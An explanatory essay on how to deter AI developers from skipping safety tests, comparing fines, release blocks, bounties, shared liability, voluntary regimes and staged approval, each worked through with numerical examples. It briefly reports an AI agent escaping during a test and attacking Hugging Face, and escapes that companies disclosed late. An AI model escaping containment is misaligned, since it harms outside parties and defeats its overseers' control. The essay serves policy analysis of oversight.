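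Suppose the developer that would gain 60 days by skipping tests also risks a worldwide block lasting until 180 days after it could lawfully have released the model. The block would take away the 60 days it hoped to gain and another 180, so L is 240 days of income. The developer complies if p is above 60/240, or 25%. The value of a day doesn't affect the result, because it appears in both the gain and the loss.

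| Penalty | Chance of punishment needed if the model adds $5bn a year | If it adds $10bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1m state fine | Impossible | Impossible |
| $1.5bn EU fine | 55% | Impossible |
| Worldwide block for 180 extra days | 25% | 25% |

Blocking a model's release takes away whatever the model would have earned, so legislators don't have to guess how much future models will earn, as they do when they set a fine. A block also takes effect before customers depend on the model, whereas London first refused to renew Uber's licence after customers had come to depend on the service.

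But the EU can block sales only in Europe. If Europe provides a fifth of the developer's income, a block there costs it the equivalent of 48 days of worldwide income. That is less than the 60 days it gains by releasing early everywhere, so a block would not deter it even if it were certain. Adding the maximum fine, worth about 110 days of the new model's income, raises the loss to 158 days and makes deterrence possible once p reaches 38%. A Californian court has an advantage because it can order a company based in the state to change how it works, wherever its customers live.

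Blocking sales of a model also doesn't stop its developer from using it internally. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so a ban on selling the models would not have prevented it. Recalling a model is even harder if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because people who have downloaded them can keep running the model.

### Why governments might hesitate

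A government that delays its own developers gives foreign rivals time to catch up, and American officials worry most about China. Similar worries about foreign competitors can weaken the enforcement of sanctions. The concern about AI is stronger when the American lead is shorter, since a 60-day delay uses up a third of a six-month lead but all of a two-month lead. Officials who expect a Chinese company to release an equally dangerous model soon may also see little point in blocking the American one.

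Supporters of a block can reply that a dangerous release may also help rivals, because competitors can study a public model and criminals or foreign governments can use it. An official could also block public sales but let the developer continue its research. That would protect more of the lead than a full block would, but leave the risks of internal use.

The EU has fewer leading developers to protect, but its companies would lose access to a tool that their American competitors could still buy. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do over the fines on Google. Bloomberg notes that the planned investigations could increase tensions.

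A regulator facing these drawbacks may prefer a milder step. Before asking for a restriction, the Commission's AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and can reopen the case if the developer breaks it. The Commission could then get better containment or more outside testing without removing a popular model. The developer has more reason to make a serious offer if it thinks the Commission might block the model.

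### The federal proposals

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that one bill before Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. Audits raise p because the government then depends less on what a company chooses to disclose. But an audit that finds a serious flaw will not delay a release if the company is free to ignore it, so somebody must be able to act on a bad result.

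Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The requirement to involve a court may make the threat of a block more credible because, as in Uber's appeals, a judge should feel less pressure from K than a minister would. It also makes it harder for a government to threaten a company's products for political reasons.

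The government could struggle to prove its case for delaying a release. Suppose officials estimate that a model has a 10% chance of causing $10bn of damage unless the developer spends another 30 days fixing it. The expected damage is $1bn, while the delay would cost the developer about $411m, so the delay is worthwhile. But a judge who required the disaster to be more likely than not would refuse to order the delay. The word "imminent" could also be an obstacle before release, because nobody is using the model yet and the harm may depend on what a future user does.

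Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until it had shown that the model was safe enough. Delay would cost the company money, so it would have reason to provide evidence quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could release the model while the government gathered its evidence, unless a judge issued a temporary order. However, a cautious or understaffed licensing agency could hold back useful models for months and suffer little for it.

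Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that wording. California's SB 53 already does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Under a single national rule, developers would not have to follow several sets of requirements, but they would also have fewer enforcers to persuade than BNP Paribas did.

### Other reasons to comply

Developers may obey a law even when the fine is trivial. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently. Another Californian law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data from January 2026. Bahrad Sokhansanj explains in a legal commentary that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs although the state had not yet enforced the law, while Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The threat of a fine doesn't easily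 explain these different responses. However, the summaries were brief and easy to produce, so this is weak evidence about what the same companies would do if a law required them to delay a valuable model.

Reputation could matter much more than the fines. If a scandal cost a developer with $50bn in revenue 1% of its sales for a year, it would lose $500m, 500 times the maximum fine under SB 53. A suit by the attorney general could therefore deter mainly through the publicity it brings. But customers can punish a developer only if they have a safer one to switch to, and there may be none if OpenAI is right that every major lab has the same problem. The victims may also be outsiders such as Hugging Face, while the customers get a more capable product.

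AI companies have a mixed record of disclosing incidents. OpenAI itself announced the July attack, and in September it published a framework for reporting such incidents even when their significance was uncertain. But Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Companies seem to care what the public thinks, which gives them a reason both to publish their safety plans and to delay bad news.

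Employees can make such delays harder. Many have valuable skills and could leave a company they thought reckless, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. Legislators removed contractors from that protection before passing the bill. In a 2024 letter quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill, current and former staff of AI companies warned that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

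Developers also have reason to fear the technology, since a catastrophe could harm their staff and families and end their business. Fear alone did not prevent the July attack, even though OpenAI, as Bonta pointed out, had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company that fears a disaster may still decide not to wait, because a 60-day delay could cost it $822m while a rival released a similar model anyway. The delay would cost less if the law made every developer wait, so a company might support rules that it would not follow alone. It would also want those rules to be as light as possible, so it is hard to tell from a company's draft bill how much it fears the risk.

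## Proposals for bounties, shared liability and staged approval in AI regulation

A $1m fine can't deter a developer that would gain $822m by skipping 60 days of tests, and officials would gain little by imposing it. To change these incentives, economists and lawyers have proposed paying people who report violations, making rival developers share the cost of a disaster, rewarding developers for joining a safety regime, and keeping a model off the market until it has passed a test.

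### Fine-insured bounties

Becker's later paper with fellow economist George Stigler, *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), addresses the bribery of enforcers. An official on a fixed salary gains nothing by imposing a $10m fine, so the official and the violator are both better off if the violator pays the official $1m to drop the case. Becker and Stigler suggested letting private individuals and companies investigate and prosecute violations, and keep the whole fine if they won. Someone who stands to receive $10m won't settle for less, and the violator has no reason to pay more. An enforcer who lost the case would have to pay the defendant's legal costs.

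Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, point out that paying private parties to enforce the law has a long precedent. For centuries England had no public prosecutors. It paid bounties for convictions and split many fines between the Crown and whoever had brought the case. It gradually dropped this system in the nineteenth century.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* would require everyone to hold insurance that covers at least a few million dollars of fines, so that competing bounty hunters can always collect. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to AI. It imagines a $1,000 fine in Arkansas for anyone who tries to advance AI, with the money going to whoever turned them in. The post labels itself a "hare-brained scheme" and aims to stop AI development altogether, but the same method could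 enforce a narrower rule, such as a duty to finish safety tests before a release.

Bounties raise the enforcer's stake, which raises the chance of punishment, p. Suppose the fine for skipping the tests is $5bn, so the developer with $822m to gain complies if p is above 16%. Suppose also that 200 employees know about the skipped tests, that each decides independently whether to report them, and that any report leads to the fine. If each employee has a one in 2,000 chance of reporting, p is about 10% and the developer skips the tests. If a bounty raises each employee's chance to one in 100, p rises to 87% and the developer complies.

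Insurance makes the fine collectable, but it also moves the loss from the developer to the insurer. If the insurer can see whether the developer runs its tests, it will charge about $4.3bn more to cover a developer that doesn't, so skipping them is no longer worthwhile. If it can't, the developer has less reason to be careful. This is moral hazard, the drawback Shavell found in compulsory insurance. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers' monitoring can outweigh moral hazard, particularly for catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers. But Trout does not think the market will produce such monitoring without a carefully designed legal mandate.

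The size of the bounty also affects deterrence. Garoupa and Klerman show in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that when the bounty is smaller than the fine, the violator can pay the informant to keep quiet, and the bounty then determines how much the violator loses. With a bounty of 30% of the fine, the top rate the US Treasury offers sanctions informants, the developer could buy silence for about $1.5bn instead of paying $5bn. The p needed to deter it would rise from 16% to 55%. Bribery is much harder when many people have the information, since the developer would have to pay off all 200 employees.

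A bounty larger than the fine could encourage violations, because an informant could pay someone to break the law and share the profit. With a bounty equal to the fine, the developer could still escape the penalty by having a friend report it and hand the money back. If the government kept a fifth of the $5bn fine, this arrangement would cost the developer $1bn, which is more than it gains from skipping the tests. Buying an informant's silence would cost at least $4bn, the amount of the bounty. A bounty somewhat below the fine therefore seems best.

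Economists disagree about whether bounty hunters would do too much or too little enforcement. Landes and Posner expected too much, because Becker's model combines very large fines with rare detection, and bounties that large would attract hunters, who would catch more violators than the state intended. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, found that hunters do too little when a violation does great harm, which is the case that matters most for AI. Almost everyone should then be deterred, but hunters who deter everyone collect no fines. Suppose hunters must spend $500m a year to keep p at 20%. With a $5bn fine, the expected fine is $1bn, which deters every developer with $822m to gain. The hunters therefore lose $500m and give up, and the violations start again. A public agency can keep going because taxpayers cover its losses.

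Polinsky's remedy is to pay competing bounty hunters an amount other than the fine. For AI developers, a simpler reply to the objection is that employees don't have to search for violations they have already seen. They don't need a steady income from fines, only a large enough reward for the one time they have something to report. The objection is stronger for violations that no insider has noticed or is willing to report.

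### Sharing the cost of a catastrophe

A bounty cannot make a developer pay more than the developer and its insurer have. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. American states have similar arrangements, in which insurance companies pay the claims of a competitor that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from factors such as the computing power it uses and its AI revenue.

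Shared liability is an answer to the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm ignores any harm beyond what it can pay. Suppose five developers each have $100bn to lose, and one of them could cause a $400bn catastrophe. A $2bn safety measure would cut the chance of that from 3% to 2%. As with Shavell's nuclear plant, the measure is worth buying, because it prevents $4bn of expected harm. But it cuts the developer's own expected loss by only $1bn, so the developer won't buy it.

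Under Friedman's scheme, the four rivals would owe the remaining $300bn, or $75bn each if they shared it equally. The measure would save each of them $750m on average. If each offered the developer $300m towards the cost, the developer would pay $800m for a measure that saves it $1bn, and all five would gain. The scheme gives the rivals an L of their own, and therefore a reason to find out what the developer is doing and to press it to stop. L for the developer that causes the harm remains $100bn.

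Friedman expects rivals to agree on common safety practices, outside audits and the sharing of safety tools, and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal. They might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it covers, as many large American law firms have done. Trout also favours a mutual for frontier AI. But rivals can press a developer only if they know what it is doing, and AI companies guard their research closely. Each rival may also hope that the others will monitor the developer.

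Sharing the cost could make developers more careless, since others would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main reply is that rivals should pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. The developer would then face the same loss as it does today and have no new reason to take risks. Friedman also notes that some moral hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Moving that burden to rivals would put it on companies that are better able to object.

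The first reply means ruining a developer before anyone else pays, and Friedman concedes that this might be unwise if the developer were close to a major advance in safety. The law could instead set a lower threshold and treat the rivals' payments as loans. Neither version would cover the worst cases. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16tn, and the five developers' combined $500bn would pay for about 3% of that.

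The scheme also depends on courts finding somebody liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make this easier. It would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or more than $1bn of property damage, so victims would not have to prove negligence. If one company trained a model and another frontier developer modified it, victims could collect full damages from either, and the one that paid could recover part of the money from the other. But the bill covers only developers that contributed to the model, so rivals that had no part in it would have no financial reason to watch those that did.

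### Joining a regime and obeying it

A government that cannot force developers into a safety regime, for example because they are based abroad, has to make joining attractive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by government should certify developers that volunteer. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is worth more to developers that have more to fear from such lawsuits.

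A developer must want to join the regime and, once inside, must want to obey it. Let M be the yearly value of membership, C the cost of following the rules and w the chance that the regime wrongly punishes an honest member. An honest member can expect

M − C − w × L.

A member that secretly cheats also gains G, which includes the compliance costs it avoids, but has the higher chance p of punishment. It can expect

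M − C + G − p × L.

Honesty pays better when

(p − w) × L > G.

This is the deterrence condition, corrected for wrongful punishment. But a developer that stays outside gets nothing and loses nothing, so an honest one joins only if

M − C > w × L.

The first condition sets a minimum for the fine and the second sets a maximum:

G/(p − w) < L < (M − C)/w.

Suppose membership is worth $600m a year, compliance costs $200m and cheating would gain $500m.

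| Chance of punishing a cheat (p) | Chance of punishing an honest member (w) | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | $2bn | $8bn |
| 10% | 5% | $10bn | $8bn |
| 10% | 1% | $5.6bn | $40bn |

No fine works in the second row. Deterring cheats takes a fine of more than $10bn, but an honest member would then expect to lose at least $500m a year to mistaken punishments. Compliance adds $200m, bringing the total to at least $700m. Membership is worth only $600m, so honest developers stay out. Raising the fine makes this worse. Catching more cheats or making fewer mistakes solves the problem, and the last row shows that a regime can work with a low detection rate if it rarely punishes the innocent.

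Membership may also be worth more when more developers belong, because fewer rivals outside the regime can undercut members by ignoring the rules. Suppose membership is worth $1bn a year multiplied by c, the share of frontier computing power inside the regime and open to verification. With a $3bn fine and a 5% chance of wrongful punishment, an honest member bears $350m a year in compliance costs and expected fines, so joining pays only if c is above 35%. Below that, developers stay out because others do, even though they would all benefit from belonging to a regime that covered 60%. Doubling the fine to $6bn raises the threshold to 50%.

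*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar pair of conditions, called obedience and feasibility, for a regulator that can test a model's answers but cannot look inside it. The paper proves that for some rules, no incentives can keep every violator out and every compliant company in. This happens when a company can pass by mixing models that would each fail. Suppose a rule allows a model to answer at most 10% of dangerous biology requests and 10% of dangerous hacking requests. One model answers none of the biology requests and 16% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, answers 8% of each kind and passes. The regulator can tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but may then exclude some companies whose models comply.

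Governments can often make a regime compulsory within their own markets instead of making it attractive. In the model, compulsion also raises M, the value of membership, because a developer that stays out loses whatever the government takes away. If outsiders lost a market that earned them $3bn a year, membership would be worth $3.6bn and honest developers would accept a fine of up to $68bn. This much wider range holds only if the government would really shut out a developer whose products its citizens use. Compulsion also has little effect on developers that don't need the market.

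### Staged approval

Bounties, liability and fines act mainly after a developer has broken a rule or caused harm, which the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks is too late. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that liability for frontier AI is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks beforehand.

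In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) give an economic argument for doing so. Economists often recommend making a company pay for the harm it does to others, so that it weighs that harm when it decides what to sell. This works if the company and the regulator agree about the risk, but AI developers and their critics disagree widely. If the company is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will, and takes risks that the regulator would reject.

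Suppose a new model is worth $5bn to its developer if released now, or $3.75bn if the developer first spends a few months testing it. The model may have a flaw that would cause $100bn of damage if it were released. The regulator puts the chance of a flaw at 10%, and the developer at 1%. The test is safe and always finds the flaw if there is one. The developer is liable for any damage and can afford to pay for it.

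| | Developer's estimate of the value | Regulator's estimate of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $4.0bn | −$5.0bn |
| Test, then release only if safe | $3.7bn | $3.4bn |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The developer releases the model untested, even though it would have to pay for all the damage. If it could pay at most $50bn, releasing now would look even better, at $4.5bn. A larger fine for causing damage has less effect on a developer that doesn't expect to cause any.

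The regulator could charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. Guerreiro and colleagues found that such a charge can produce the right decision about the final release, but not about how many people should take part in the test, because an optimistic developer would expose too many people. The regulator could adjust the charge if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

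They therefore recommend direct control in two stages. The regulator first either approves the AI model or limits the developer to a test with a set number of users. After the test, it approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI model. This lowers G instead of raising L, because a developer cannot profit from a wide release that the regulator has not allowed. In their theoretical model, this approach gives the best result even when developers can't pay for all the harm they might do. Financial regulators already use something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting companies try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed.

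The argument is less convincing for the most dangerous models. In the paper, a test's harm is proportional to the number of users, and the first few users provide information quickly, so a small enough test is always worthwhile. But an AI agent that escapes during a test can do great harm with no users, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The paper also assumes that a developer can reverse a release, but it cannot once it has published a model's weights.

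A regulator could partly answer this objection by adding an earlier stage, in which developers need approval for their test environment before running a dangerous model in it. Guerreiro and colleagues count hired experts' attempts to find a model's weaknesses as a kind of test, so the first stage need not involve the public. They warn that approval would require large public investment in computing power and expertise, and that dominant companies might shape the rules in their own favor.

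### Who would collect the fine or refuse approval

Each of these schemes still works only if someone acts against the developer. An informant earns a bounty only if a court convicts the developer and someone collects the fine. Becker and Stigler's version helps by letting private enforcers bring cases themselves. The watchdog group that accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 could not do this. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also let victims sue, so a case could go ahead even if officials who wanted to protect the industry declined to pursue it.

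Shared liability could make the threat harder to carry out. After the $400bn catastrophe in the example, a court would have to bankrupt one developer and take $75bn from each of the other four. That might cripple the whole industry, so K would be enormous and the government would be under pressure to rescue it. Developers could reduce this problem by paying into a mutual every year, so that some of the money would be set aside before a catastrophe.

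A voluntary regime has a similar weakness if it punishes cheats by expelling them. Suppose the regime in the earlier example covers 40% of frontier computing power and catches a member with a quarter of that share cheating. Expelling it would cut coverage to 30%, below the 35% needed for honest developers to want to belong, so the others might leave too. A large member could therefore expect the regime to be reluctant to expel it.

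Staged approval has an advantage over fines when officials are hesitant. A model stays off the market until the regulator acts, so hesitation delays its release instead of letting a violator escape punishment. The official must still be willing to refuse approval in the end. A developer that expects to earn $13.7m a day from the model will press hard for approval, and customers and politicians who want to use it may do the same.
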